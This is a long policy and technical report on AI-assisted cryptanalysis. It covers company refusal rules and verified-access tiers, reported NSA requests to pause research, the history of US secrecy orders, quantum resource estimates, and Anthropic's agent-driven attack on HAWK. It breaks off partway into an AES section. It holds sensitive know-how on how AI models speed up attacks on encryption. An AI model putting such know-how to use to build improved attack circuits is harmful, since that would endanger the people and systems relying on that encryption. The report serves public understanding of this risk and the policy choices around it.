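The December 2024 version of Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bans content that facilitates malware or the disruption of other people's services, but does not mention cryptanalysis. It predates all the discoveries that prompted Anthropic's rule. The developer of a model with public weights could put Anthropic's clause into its licence, but could not force a filter to run on users' own computers.

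### Whether credentials should unlock an answer

For most security work, both companies already give more help to people who prove who they are. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels.

| Level | Who can apply | What it allows | What applicants show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming flaws | Identity, and an account of their security work |
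| Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and writing exploits | Evidence such as testing certificates, accreditation or past reports |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Authority to test such systems, in a review that involves the US government |

OpenAI has a similar arrangement called Daybreak. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* says the aim is to get advanced models to trusted defenders before attackers use AI on a large scale. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders a general model with looser restrictions. Daybreak Red adds a specialised model for confirming exploits and advanced research into flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), which also reports that OpenAI expanded the programme after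 many defenders had met high refusal rates from leading models. The Next Web reported that members accept identity checks and monitoring and sign legal undertakings. Since September, individual members have also needed a physical security key to log in.

Anthropic's new rule makes no exception for any of its three levels. An approved team could use Claude to attack an interbank payment system, with the operator's permission, but not to look for a new weakness in the encryption that protects the payments.

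There are sound reasons to refuse work on new attacks. An operator can consent to a test of its own payment system and repair whatever the testers find, but it can't consent on behalf of everyone else who uses the same encryption. The result is also hard to contain. A report on one bank's servers loses most of its value to a thief once the bank has fixed them, while a new attack on elliptic curves may fit into a few pages and would stay useful for years. Someone who stole it from an honest researcher's poorly protected laptop could do as much damage as a dishonest researcher.

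The existing credentials also don't measure the right thing. The certificates that Anthropic accepts show that someone can break into networks, and have little to do with number theory. They also don't show whether the holder would report a discovery or keep it secret. Some of the world's best cryptanalysts work for intelligence agencies, which may require them to keep their discoveries secret.

However, academic cryptographers are unusually easy to identify. They form a small community, publish under their own names and have often spent years reporting flaws to the people who could fix them. The ban shuts them out along with anonymous strangers. Castro's objection, made the day before Anthropic announced its rule, was to government limits, but it applies equally well to limits set by a company. If only AI companies can use the best models to test encryption, the public also has to take their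 word for what those models can do.

Governments might get different treatment. Anthropic's November policy allowed it to agree on tailored restrictions with certain government customers if it judged the safeguards adequate. The December announcement mentions no such agreement for cryptanalysis. If Anthropic made one, a codebreaking agency could get help that a university department could not. OpenAI's policies also allow case-by-case exceptions for particular partners. Their only example is national security, intelligence and law enforcement work, though the general wording could also cover a group of academic cryptographers.

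The objections to credentials are much more convincing for some targets than for others. Another attack on RSA or elliptic curves would mostly give defenders one more reason to follow advice the NSA has already given them, and a leak could be disastrous, so there is a good case for refusing even a distinguished professor. With candidate designs and shortened ciphers, a leak would harm almost no one and the results would help NIST choose well. Anthropic could open that work to named cryptographers who agree to keep their results secure and to report any serious flaw to NIST before publishing it. ML-KEM and ML-DSA are harder to classify, because people are starting to depend on them but still have time to change their minds.

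## The case for government control of the research

Anthropic wrote its own ban on new attacks and could change it at any time. People who see a serious flaw in encryption as a matter of national security object to letting a company set this rule. They think the state should decide who looks for such attacks, who learns the results and when to publish them.

Sam Altman largely agrees, though the rules would bind his company. On the podcast where he backed the government's role, he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and included "who sees what when" among the government's decisions, according to Geo News. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI's Altman says US government to oversee cryptography*, also quotes him as expecting "a new level of closeness in partnership" between the government and the companies. His agreement carries some weight, but government control would also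 spare OpenAI a hard decision, and the company would not fall behind its American rivals if the rules bound them too.

### What the NSA reportedly proposed

On 6 December Reuters reported that the NSA had shared three proposals with AI companies. The report, which Geo News carried, relied on two unnamed sources.

The first proposal would require people in the AI industry to hold a US security clearance for sensitive work on cryptography. A clearance is official permission to see classified information, granted after a background investigation and, as a rule, only to American citizens. The government often requires clearances for contractors on secret projects but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. AI companies, which employ many foreign researchers, would have to seek exemptions or reserve the most important work for American staff.

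The second would limit how far commercial customers can use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Anthropic's new rule already does much of this, although no public evidence shows that the company adopted it at the agency's request.

Under the third proposal, the NSA would get a first look at any significant finding. Anthropic and OpenAI have already voluntarily done something similar with their own discoveries. Researchers would lose little if the agency had 90 days to comment, but if it could block publication indefinitely, that would amount to censorship. Reuters reported no time limit and could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

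It is also unclear what law the NSA would rely on. President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, which doesn't normally include a company's own research. In 1946 Congress made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but it has never done the same for cryptography. The Commerce Department can restrict some of what companies share with foreigners. Beyond that, the government would need a new law, a contract or the companies' consent. So far it seems to have relied on consent, though a company that wants the government's business may find it hard to refuse.

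### The reported pauses and the NSA's reply

The public learned about the pauses over a week, almost entirely from unnamed people. The first report came on 30 November, when The Information described Mark Chen's instruction to researchers at OpenAI. According to Free Press Journal, Chen told them to "tread carefully" and compared the danger with two flaws that had forced emergency repairs in October to PHP, a programming language behind about 70 per cent of the web. The instruction also covered lattices and stopped staff from running their own open-ended research with the models, but it did not end OpenAI's work on cryptography.

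On 3 December the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency wanted any further research confined to a small team working closely with it, and that it made the request before rumours spread that Anthropic had broken RSA. Reuters then reported that the NSA had also asked Google.

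| Company | What unnamed people told reporters | What the company has said publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | On hold since October, at the NSA's request | It consults the government on disclosure; it has not confirmed a pause |
| Google | Almost at a standstill since November, at the NSA's request | It did not respond to Reuters |
| OpenAI | Paused at the NSA's request, with limits on what staff may ask its models | Altman accepts government control of the research; the company has not confirmed a pause |

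The closest thing to confirmation of the reported halt is Anthropic and OpenAI's commitment to restrict their internal models as well as their commercial ones. But the companies could restrict their models without halting research, and accounts differ on how complete the halt was. One of Reuters's sources said the leading companies were at a virtual standstill, while VandeHei wrote in Axios that it was unclear whether all of them had stopped. Anthropic published its lattice papers almost two months into its reported pause, though it may have finished the research earlier.

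VandeHei's article, published a few hours before the Reuters report, explains what alarmed the agency. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian office that tests AI models, that they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could if they used enough computing power. VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. The article names no source for any of this, but it fits what the agency has said openly. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models. The deputy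 director also described the agency's part in a voluntary testing programme, without naming the companies in it.

The NSA replied on 8 December, telling Axios that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", but was helping the laboratories defend themselves against foreign intelligence services that were targeting "their models, research, and people". Lotz (2026), in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, quotes the statement at length. The statement does not rule out a request for a pause, because an agency could ask three companies to stop work on one branch of mathematics and still believe that it was not slowing technology in general. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, noted that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause. Reuters asked for further comment and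 got no immediate answer, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026).

### Why the NSA might be the right judge

The NSA has employed mathematicians to make and break codes since 1952, and VandeHei considers it the only federal agency able to test the best models and deal with a sudden failure of encryption. The NSA has sometimes been years ahead of everyone else. In 1993 NIST published a hash function that the NSA had designed, and two years later replaced it with a slightly altered version because the NSA had found a flaw that it would not describe. In 1998 two French cryptographers, Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux, published an attack that worked on the original but not on the replacement. Everyone who had switched was safer because of knowledge that only the NSA had at the time.

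The agency also knows things about adversaries that no company can find out. A laboratory that discovers a flaw has to guess whether China has found it too and which military systems would fail if it had, while the NSA may know from intercepted communications. That knowledge affects when to announce the flaw, because a warning is urgent if an adversary is already reading the traffic but might be better delayed if nobody else is close to finding the flaw.

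A government can also ask all the leading companies to stop at once. A company that stops alone may worry that a competitor will carry on, make the discovery and get the credit. If VandeHei is right that the remaining work needs enormous computing power, very few organisations can do it, so it is easier to supervise than mathematics that needs only pencil and paper.

Government control could also reduce the risk of theft, because the NSA has more experience than the companies at keeping foreign intelligence services out. Security clearances would presumably make it harder for a spy to get a job near the research, though they are no guarantee, since Edward Snowden had one when he took classified documents from the NSA.

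### An agency that also breaks codes

Because the NSA also reads foreign communications, a flaw can be worth more to it unrepaired. It has handled this conflict both well and badly, and did both in the 1970s when it advised IBM on DES, the cipher that AES later replaced. According to the agency's declassified history, it helped to strengthen DES against every attack except trying all the keys, but also pressed IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days.

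Dual_EC_DRBG, the random-number generator with the suspected back door, is the more damaging case. The design NIST standardised in 2006 contained fixed numbers that the NSA had supplied. Anyone who had chosen those numbers in the right way could predict the generator's output and work out the keys made with it. In 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything.

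If the agency did plant a back door, it may have gained years of access to some encrypted traffic, but it has never said so, and outsiders can't measure the benefit. The harm is easier to see. NIST told people to stop using the generator in September 2013 and dropped it from its recommendations the following year. Outside advisers told NIST to hire more cryptographers so it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. In 2015 Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers worked out that an intruder had replaced one of the fixed numbers in Juniper's version of the generator several years earlier, and could probably use the suspected back door to read traffic that customers thought was private.

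The NSA's conduct this December looks better. If it were exploiting the new weaknesses, its call for everyone to abandon the older methods would eventually end that access. This is real evidence that the agency put defence first, but it isn't proof, because migration takes years and the agency has not said which methods are affected. The conflict of interest doesn't rule out a first look, but it is a strong reason not to give it to the NSA alone. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation belongs to NIST, which doesn't collect intelligence, and the companies have reportedly briefed it already.

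### Rules that nobody can contest

VandeHei compares the NSA's scrutiny of models to "a secret regulatory regime" and calls it smart and proactive. But researchers can't appeal against a rule they don't know exists, and outsiders can't point out that it forbids something harmless. The history of controls on cryptography suggests this matters, because officials made mistakes and usually corrected them only after somebody complained in public.

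The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid inventors from disclosing the contents of a patent application, even if no public money paid for the work. In April 1978, at the NSA's request, the Patent Office sent secrecy orders to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed an encryption device, and to Carl Nicolai, who had invented a voice scrambler for radios with three partners in Seattle. Both men faced up to two years in prison if they disclosed their inventions. Davida's university protested, newspapers covered both cases, and the government withdrew Davida's order within two months and Nicolai's in October. The orders delayed the two inventions by a few months and brought them far more attention than they would otherwise have received. The Act remains in force, and thousands of orders under it still stand, most of them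 on other subjects.

Bobby Ray Inman, then the NSA's director, still worried about what academics might publish and suggested a law to restrict it. In 1981, a committee under the American Council on Education proposed a milder scheme. Authors would send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publication, the agency could ask for changes, and authors were free to ignore it. Davida, who sat on the committee, dissented even from that. Many authors took part at first, and the agency objected to few papers. The NSA therefore saw much of the field's work early and put little burden on researchers. A first look today is meant to achieve roughly the same thing.

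The voluntary review scheme was weakest when the NSA really wanted something kept secret. In 1989 Ralph Merkle of Xerox wrote a paper on fast ciphers for ordinary computers. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox agreed, but a copy reached John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who posted it on the internet. As the field grew and spread abroad, authors stopped using the scheme, though no one formally abolished it.

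*Bernstein v. United States* tested a compulsory rule. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but the State Department told him he needed the kind of licence required for arms exports. He sued in 1995. The trial judge held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and in May 1999 two of three appeal judges agreed that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. They objected that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and provided no effective court review.

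Bernstein's case was not the final victory for publishing code that people often call it. The appeal court withdrew its ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules in January 2000 before that happened. A judge dismissed what remained in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the rules against work like Bernstein's. For most of a decade, the controls had hindered someone who turned out to be very good at defence. He went on to design Curve25519 and ChaCha20, which now help to protect a large share of web traffic.

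It is hard to say how the courts would treat the present proposals. Letting the government see research first and block its publication would closely resemble the licensing that the appeal judges rejected, but their opinion was withdrawn and is not binding. The government could argue that the other proposals don't restrain speech, because a clearance requirement controls who does the research and a limit on customers controls what a company sells. But it would have to publish the rule or admit to it before it could make that argument in court. Even the inventors of 1978 could appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation, and no report mentions anything similar for researchers at AI companies.

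### Laboratories beyond the government's reach

Anthropic and OpenAI conceded in their joint statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". Governments have found it difficult to keep mathematics to themselves even when their own employees discovered it. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British codebreaking agency GCHQ, devised what is essentially RSA in 1973, and the agency kept it secret until 1997. Three researchers at MIT found the same method independently in 1977. GCHQ therefore had a four-year lead, but it doesn't seem to have made much use of it.

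The American government has also tried to restrict the work of foreign researchers. In January 1987, at the Army's request, the Patent Office put a secrecy order on a method for proving one's identity without revealing a password. Its inventors, Adi Shamir, Amos Fiat and Uriel Feige, worked in Israel and had already presented the idea at conferences. The government soon withdrew the order, reportedly with the help of the NSA, which could see that it was pointless.

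Today's research may be easier to contain if it depends on models and computing power that only a few companies have, though nobody knows how long that advantage would last. American rules could at least make it harder for a Chinese laboratory to copy American work, but strict security around the models and unpublished results seems more useful for that than a citizenship rule. A citizenship rule would exclude many of the people best able to find the flaws and could send some of them to laboratories abroad.

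## What stands between a quantum algorithm and a working attack

Anthropic's rule treats new quantum attacks like new attacks for ordinary computers, although a quantum attack is useless without a quantum computer. Even a perfect explanation of Shor's algorithm from a model would not let someone without one decrypt a message. People who want models to answer freely point to this gap between knowing an algorithm and being able to run it. Those who want refusals respond that better algorithms have been narrowing the gap, and that AI now helps find them.

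### Why an attack needs so many qubits

Qubits are fragile, and even in good hardware about one operation in a thousand goes wrong. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, assumed that error rate for a computation with about three billion Toffoli gates, a basic but resource-intensive operation. Without error correction, some three million of those gates would go wrong and the answer would be useless.

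Engineers therefore use error correction, which spreads the information in one reliable logical qubit over many noisy physical qubits. Repeated checks among the physical qubits reveal errors without disturbing the information, and an ordinary computer uses the results to work out what to fix. Adding more physical qubits makes the logical qubit more reliable if their error rate is below a certain threshold, but less reliable if it is above.

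To estimate the resources for an attack, a researcher first counts how many logical qubits the algorithm needs at once and how many resource-intensive operations it performs. More operations mean more chances of failure, so a longer computation needs more physical qubits for each logical one. The running time is roughly the number of operations that must happen in sequence, multiplied by the time each takes.

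*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates the resources a quantum computer would need to break the 256-bit elliptic curve cryptography that protects Bitcoin. The team, most of whom work at Google Quantum AI, withheld the circuits but reported that they need at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates. At 15 microseconds a gate, the attack would take about 23 minutes. It would require fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, or roughly 400 for each logical one. A second version uses 1,450 logical qubits but needs 70 million gates and takes about 18 minutes, so a designer can shorten the attack by building a larger machine.

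### How far the estimates have fallen

In 2010, estimates for breaking RSA-2048 were about a billion physical qubits, according to *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026). Gidney and Ekerå reduced this to 20 million, and Gidney reduced it to under one million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (2025). Both estimates assumed a flat grid of superconducting qubits, each connected only to its neighbours, with an error rate of 0.1 per cent. Google's elliptic-curve estimate assumed the same hardware.

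Two estimates assume other kinds of machine. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) assumes single atoms that lasers hold in place and move around. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) assumes superconducting circuits that inherently suppress one of the two main kinds of error.

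| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | About 26,000 atoms | About 10 days |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | RSA-2048 | About 102,000 atoms | 97 days |
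| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 cat qubits | 3.14 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | At most 30,000 cat qubits | 1 hour |

The machine estimated in 2025 would use far fewer qubits than the 2019 one but run for much longer, so the total qubit-hours fall only slightly. Twenty million qubits for 8 hours is 160 million qubit-hours, and Gidney's exact figure of 897,864 qubits for a week is about 150 million. Still, a machine with a twentieth of the qubits is presumably much easier to build, and an attacker who wants one valuable key can probably wait a week.

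Those two papers assumed the same hardware, so the whole fall came from better methods. Researchers had generally assumed that factoring a number needed at least one logical qubit for each of its bits. In 2024 Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher found a way to use fewer, but it needed about two trillion Toffoli gates. Gidney cut that number more than a hundredfold. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026) reports an overall fall from about 6,190 logical qubits to 1,399.

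The figures for atoms and cat qubits depend much more on hardware that nobody has built. The 10,000 atoms in the title of Cain and colleagues' paper are the size of their smallest machine, which would take almost three years to break one elliptic-curve key, roughly a hundred times as long as their fastest. Cain and colleagues also assume that a round of error checks takes a millisecond, while recent experiments on smaller systems took several. Jeff Thompson, a Princeton physicist who runs a competing company, says in *AI Helped Spark a Quantum Breakthrough. The World 'Is Not Prepared'* (Ostrovsky, 2026) that many of the assumptions are untested and that it is "very easy" to shrink a machine on paper by assuming better qubits.

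Much of the saving in the atomic design comes from newer error-correcting codes, which pack many logical qubits into one block. The team behind the half-million-qubit design, also for atoms, wrote in May that nobody had demonstrated even the most basic operations with this family of codes. By October, Żarski and colleagues cited significant experimental progress but still considered the codes difficult to scale up to a large machine.

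Even the more conventional estimates leave out some practical problems. Ivezic (2026) notes in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* that Gidney assumes a grid with no defective qubits. Real chips have some, and working around them takes extra qubits. The estimates are useful for showing how the required resources change when one thing improves, but they are too optimistic to serve as a hardware specification.

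### What the best machines can do

According to *Quantum Horizon* (2026), the largest machines of mid-2026 had about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits. IBM's Condor chip has 1,121, and Atom Computing's array has 1,180. An attack on elliptic curves would need about 400 times as many, by Google's estimate. Researchers at Harvard, MIT and the company QuEra have demonstrated up to 96 logical qubits. That is proportionally much closer to the 1,200 logical qubits the attack needs, but a logical qubit that lasts for a short experiment may be far too unreliable for the attack's 90 million operations.

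The larger gap is in the number of operations. In November, Quantinuum and JPMorganChase ran error-corrected algorithms on a machine that uses electrically charged atoms. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) reports that one of the largest runs used 12 logical qubits, made from 97 physical ones, and 2,132 physical two-qubit gates. Google's attack needs over 40,000 times as many operations, and each acts on logical qubits, which takes far more work than acting on physical ones. The researchers said they had not established fault tolerance, meaning full protection against errors, for the whole computation.

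The atomic estimates make the gap look smaller. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a Caltech group that held and controlled 6,100 atoms at once, nearly a quarter of the 26,000 in Cain and colleagues' faster design, but did not calculate anything with them. The number of reliable operations suggests that an attack is much further off than the few years someone might guess from the number of atoms alone. No one has yet come close to combining the necessary number of atoms with the necessary number of reliable operations.

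When a large enough machine exists, it will probably belong to a government or a big company. A criminal might try to rent time on it, as customers already do with today's machines over the internet, but the operator would have a good chance of noticing a job that tied up the machine for hours or days.

AI help with a quantum algorithm therefore gives an attacker almost no uplift for now, because the attack will fail with or without it. But someone who gets an efficient attack circuit from a model this year can keep it until there is a machine to run it on, and a smaller circuit needs a smaller machine. A refusal policy based only on today's hardware would not account for this later risk.

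### What AI has contributed so far

AI has already helped produce one of the estimates in the table. Robert Huang, who worked on the atomic design with Cain, told Ostrovsky that the team's key algorithms were at first "about 1,000 times worse". Huang used a tool that gets language models such as Gemini and Claude to propose thousands of variations and keep the best. The results made the design workable. Huang said that without AI the team would probably have tried a few ideas and given up. John Preskill, another co-author and a pioneer of the field, said people still asked the questions and steered the work. The team then spent months checking what the AI had found.

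Some of the team founded Oratomic, a company that hopes to build such a machine, so they have a commercial reason to be optimistic about the design. It is less clear that they have a commercial reason to exaggerate AI's part in it. The draft paper did not mention AI.

By October, the models were doing more of the work. In *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026) gave a model eight tasks, from chemistry to number theory, and used a separate program to check and score each attempt. On seven tasks, the model's designs used fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates than the best published ones. On the eighth, an arithmetic operation also useful for elliptic curves, the model found a new design with a better balance between qubits and Toffoli gates.

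*Claude提出新量子電路，如何省下計算過程的「草稿」？* (林, 2026) reports that the model was Claude Mythos 5 and that the elliptic-curve task ran for about 53 hours. The researchers gave the first instructions and occasionally asked the model to search more widely, but did little else. Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026) concludes that practical quantum computers could arrive sooner than people had expected.

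Google DeepMind had similar results with teams of AI agents, which had to prove that each program was correct and what resources it would need to run. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Kohli, 2026) reports a 290-fold improvement in one kind of quantum arithmetic. Simulations relevant to fusion, light-driven chemistry and the way the body breaks down drugs improved by factors of 11, 8 and 2.5. The company's announcement, *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026), presented all this as help for science. Ryan Babbush is also the first author of Google's elliptic-curve estimate, so the same expert works on both peaceful simulations and the resources needed for attacks.

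*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open competition that provides the best evidence of what people outside the large laboratories can do. More than a hundred people, from specialists to enthusiasts with unrelated backgrounds, used AI agents to reduce the computing resources needed for the main step in a quantum attack on Bitcoin's elliptic curve. The score was the number of logical qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates, and participants cut it by 86.1 per cent in about eight weeks.

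That percentage overstates the advance, because the organisers' starting point was well behind the best existing work. The winning entry's score was about 50 per cent lower than the one Google reported for the same step, and a version the organisers adapted to fit a full attack was about a third lower, although the counting rules differ. Even so, a loosely organised group matched or beat one of the best teams in the world within two months, which would have been very unlikely without AI.

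In the competition, agents were good at building, testing and refining circuits, but people chose the direction and supplied most of the larger ideas. One of the most important improvements drew on existing research that no agent had connected to the problem. Agents quickly adopted the idea after Schrottenloher published a paper that applied it to elliptic curves.

All of these projects suited AI unusually well because an ordinary computer could check and score each attempt, often quickly. But to build the machine, engineers have to make and cool chips, or line up lasers, and then find out what went wrong. AI can help with that too, but it can't run thousands of trials of a new factory overnight. So if the resources the circuit needs are halved, I wouldn't conclude that the time until an attack has halved too.

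### Why symmetric ciphers are less exposed

Shor's algorithm works because factoring and discrete logarithms have a hidden regularity that a quantum computer can detect. A good symmetric cipher is designed to have no such regularity, so an attacker has to fall back on Grover's general search algorithm. In the 1990s, mathematicians proved that no quantum algorithm can search an unstructured list much faster than Grover's.

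The main obstacle to a quantum search for an AES-128 key is running time, not the number of qubits. Żarski and colleagues list 2,953 logical qubits for the search, only about twice Gidney's estimate for RSA-2048. But the search takes about 2^64 steps, one after another. Even at one microsecond per step, which is far faster than is realistic, it would take about 585,000 years. Using a million machines would shorten it only a thousandfold, to almost six centuries.

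Faster algorithms seem unlikely to change this much. DeepMind's agents improved quantum arithmetic 290-fold but parallel search at most 1.4-fold. In November, an AI-assisted proof settled a related question, the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026) reports that the proof establishes that a quantum computer can save an exponential number of reads of its input only when the problem has structure. The theorem doesn't rule out useful structure in AES, but nobody has published any that would let a quantum computer break the full cipher.

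NIST still approves AES-128, although several agencies recommend AES-256 for data that must stay secret for a long time. A question about running Grover's algorithm against AES therefore deserves less caution than one about Shor's algorithm, even though both are about quantum attacks on encryption.

### Which questions bring an attack closer

A textbook explanation of Shor's algorithm contributes the least to an attack, because any government that could build the quantum computer needed for one already employs people who know the algorithm.

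Questions about simulating chemistry are far from an attack, but simulations and attacks both need quantum arithmetic and long, reliable computations. Babbush and colleagues show that the computing resources needed to simulate FeMoco, the part of an enzyme that helps bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia, have fallen dramatically, as have those needed for factoring. A chemist who asks a model for a more efficient simulation may get a trick that someone else could adapt for an attack. This connection is weak, and a model that refused because of it would have to refuse most useful work on quantum algorithms.

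Error correction has a much stronger effect. A code protects a logical qubit the same way whatever algorithm uses it, so a code that needs half as many physical qubits roughly halves the size of the machine for every algorithm. Caltech's *Theoretical discovery opens the door to building quantum computers* presented the atomic design as a route to useful quantum computers in general, with 10,000 to 20,000 qubits instead of the millions people had expected. Alice &amp; Bob's *Our estimate for factoring RSA-2048 with cat qubits* makes the same point about chemistry and materials. The company, which makes cat qubits, lowered its own estimate for RSA-2048 from about 350,000 qubits in 2023 to just under 100,000 in 2024 and about 23,000 in 2026.

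AI can also help find better error-correcting codes. IBM Research's *Can LLMs discover quantum error correction codes?* describes a search, guided by language models, that quickly found 465 candidates. Most may turn out to be of little use, but a single good one could matter more than a clever attack circuit. Cain and colleagues' codes need about a hundredth as many physical qubits as standard ones, while the competition on elliptic curves roughly halved the resources needed for one step. A filter that looks for terms from cryptanalysis would block work on the attack circuit but allow work on the error-correcting code. Blocking both would stop research that nearly every peaceful use of quantum computers depends on.

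A resource estimate gives the size of the quantum computer an attack would need, but not instructions for building or programming it. Defenders need that figure to decide how quickly to replace their encryption, and an estimate that is too high may lead them to wait. A model that helps someone compare published estimates gives an attacker almost nothing. But if someone asks the model for a lower estimate, it has to find a more efficient method, which is an improved attack.

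Improved attack circuits are the closest to a working attack. Few people outside research have a legitimate use for them, they could stay useful for decades, and a government with a secret quantum computer might benefit from them before anyone else knew the machine existed. Anthropic's December rule would probably restrict a customer who wanted to repeat the elliptic-curve part of Claude's October work.

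The case for refusing these requests is reasonable, but weaker than the case for refusing to help with attacks on ordinary computers. An attacker would not benefit for some time, and many systems will have moved to post-quantum methods by then. One company's refusal would also achieve little by itself, because participants in the competition used GPT, Claude, Grok and two Chinese models, GLM and Kimi, and published their circuits.

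### Controls on the hardware

Governments have mostly tried to control the machines. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for exporting advanced quantum computers to most countries. A machine with 34 qubits can need a licence if its error rate is very low, and every machine with 2,000 or more qubits needs one. The rules also cover special cooling equipment and some related software and know-how, but not published research. Britain and several other countries adopted similar controls that year.

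This approach fits the evidence on where the danger lies. The smallest estimate in the table for breaking RSA-2048 is about eleven times the 2,000 qubits at which every machine needs a licence, so the controls apply long before a machine becomes dangerous. A quantum computer that fills a room is also much harder to smuggle than a file, which is consistent with Sherman's finding that export controls have worked better on physical goods than on software.

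Export controls can't stop a country from building its own machine. In 2025 Chinese physicists published results from Zuchongzhi 3.0, a superconducting processor with 105 qubits, the same number as Google's Willow chip. They wouldn't need an export licence to use a better attack circuit or error-correcting code published abroad, and either would reduce the size of the machine they had to build.

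## How much AI adds to code-breaking on ordinary computers

Attacks that run on ordinary computers need no new machine, so any AI help in finding such an attack counts as uplift immediately. Most of the public evidence comes from two experiments that Anthropic published on 28 July 2026, a test of AI models that was published on 20 July, and academic work using models that anyone can buy or download. This evidence doesn't include the most serious case, because Anthropic and OpenAI have kept their later findings about deployed cryptography secret.

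### The attack on HAWK

HAWK was a candidate for a new post-quantum signature standard. It was fast, its signatures were only 555 bytes long, and NIST had moved it into the third round in May. An Anthropic researcher used several agents, all running the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview, to look for a better attack. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised the agents on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas. The agents read the published research, ran experiments, and found and tested an attack in about 60 hours. Anthropic put the cost of running the model at roughly $100,000.

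HAWK's designers provided a small version, HAWK-256, as a target for attackers. Anthropic estimates that finding a working key for it used to take about 2^64 steps and now takes 2^38. Each increase of 1 in the exponent doubles the number of steps, so the old attack took 2^26 (about 67 million) times as many steps as the new one. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the new attack takes about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. If the time is proportional to the number of steps, the same server would previously have needed about 28,000 years.

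The attack is still far from practical against the two versions of HAWK that the designers proposed for real use. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) estimates that breaking HAWK-512 now takes 2^108 elementary operations instead of 2^150, and breaking HAWK-1024 takes 2^182 instead of 2^288. A computer performing a billion billion operations a second would need about ten million years to break HAWK-512. Anthropic's announcement described the result as effectively cutting HAWK's key strength in half, which slightly overstates it. The attack halves the size of the hardest problem an attacker has to solve, but the exponents fell by only 28 per cent for HAWK-512 and 37 per cent for HAWK-1024.

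HAWK was not yet in use, so the attack put no one's data at risk, but it ended HAWK's chances of becoming a standard. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and its designers decided a larger version could not compete.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, gave advance copies of its research to the US government and industry partners, and posted the result on NIST's public forum on 28 July. According to Qtonic Quantum's *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* (2026), a cryptographer replied within about five hours that an independent check had confirmed the result, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the post. They had already known about the attack for weeks, so the 17 hours don't show how quickly a team could evaluate such a result from scratch.

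### The attack on seven rounds of AES

The other experiment targeted a version of AES-128 shortened from ten rounds to seven. A second Anthropic researcher built software that let Mythos Preview propose ideas, test them and criticise the results, and asked the model to improve on the best published attacks.

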